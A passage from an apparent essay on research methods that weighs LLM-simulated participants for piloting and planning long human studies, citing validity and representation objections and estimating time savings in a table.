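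The file should also contain simple baseline forecasts, such as one that assumes nobody changes. Suppose Kirk and colleagues had registered a forecast that the warm chatbots' lead in engagingness would shrink from 11 points to 9 by session 20. The lead actually shrank to about 4, so the forecast would have been more accurate than the no-change baseline but would have missed most of the decline. The registry should keep the file sealed until the last wave, because staff who know the prediction might treat participants differently.

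Registration doesn't lengthen the study, and it makes the study a test of simulation that no model can pass by recall. It also puts failures on record. Hullman and colleagues make a similar proposal for simulated rankings. If laboratories routinely reported both how they used simulations and their final human results, researchers could learn how coarse the rankings are. After a few dozen long studies, they would know which kinds of slow change, if any, a simulation can predict.

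### Pilots and replacements

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for optimism in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five obstacles: simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are skewed toward pleasing the user, come from mechanisms unlike human ones, and may be inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have used only a few of the available remedies, such as detailed interviews or training on social science data. They think researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. False positives are a bigger problem when planning a long study, because each one can take months to rule out.

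Critics object to replacing participants partly because they doubt that simulated responses are valid. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe a test by Gao and colleagues in which a player picks a number from 11 to 20, wins that many points, and wins 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Cummins cites a study by Schröder and colleagues that changed the meaning of moral dilemmas while keeping the wording similar. People changed their judgements, but the models gave almost the same ratings.

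The other objection concerns representation. Cummins warns that simulating vulnerable or hard-to-reach groups may create an illusion of including them while speaking over them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of the kind such critics fear. The researchers asked 673 Americans how stimulating they found short videos and had two models predict each person's ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.14 and people scored 0.29 with one another. The models' ratings showed a difference between younger and older viewers that was absent from the human ratings, and understated a real difference between men and women. When the researchers deliberately gave one of the models another person's profile, its agreement with the real viewer fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

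Better models may answer the objection about validity, but they can't fully answer the one about representation, because researchers ask people questions partly to hear answers they didn't expect. The two sides disagree less about planning than they seem to. Shrestha and colleagues recommend simulations for refining study protocols and spotting risks, and Anthis and colleagues recommend much the same for now. In the Ethiopian survey, using simulated participants even made the questions fit more women. But a model with an outdated picture of a group will miss some of that group's real misunderstandings, so a simulated pilot works best when a small human one follows it.

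### Which weeks a simulation saves

Most of these uses help with preparation, which is not included in the earlier formula for a study's length (*R* + *D* + *A*, for recruitment, participation and analysis). Nobody appears to have measured how much time they save in long studies, so the figures here are rough estimates for a four-week trial.

| Use | Part of the schedule | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
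| Finding misread questions | Preparation | About a week, if it replaces a round of human piloting |
| Rehearsing the software | Preparation | Up to four weeks, if the team would otherwise rehearse at full length |
| Choosing among versions | Preparation | A week or two for each short human experiment it replaces |
| Testing the analysis code | Analysis | A week or two |
| Giving an adaptive app a head start | Participation | None, but early users get better suggestions |
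| Setting the sample size | Recruitment | Illusory, if the trial is then too small |
| Registering a forecast | Preparation | None; it adds a day or two |

Suppose a trial needs six weeks of preparation, three of recruitment, four of participation and three of analysis. If simulation cuts preparation to three weeks and analysis to two, the total falls by a quarter, from 16 weeks to 12. If participation lasts a year instead, the same four-week reduction is only 6% of the total.

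Simulations can also save time in a year-long study by preventing a restart. Suppose that one such study in five has a fault that the team discovers only at the end, and the team then has to repeat 55 weeks of recruitment and participation. The average delay is 11 weeks per study. If a simulated rehearsal caught half of these faults, it would save an average of five and a half weeks per study, more than faster preparation and analysis combined.
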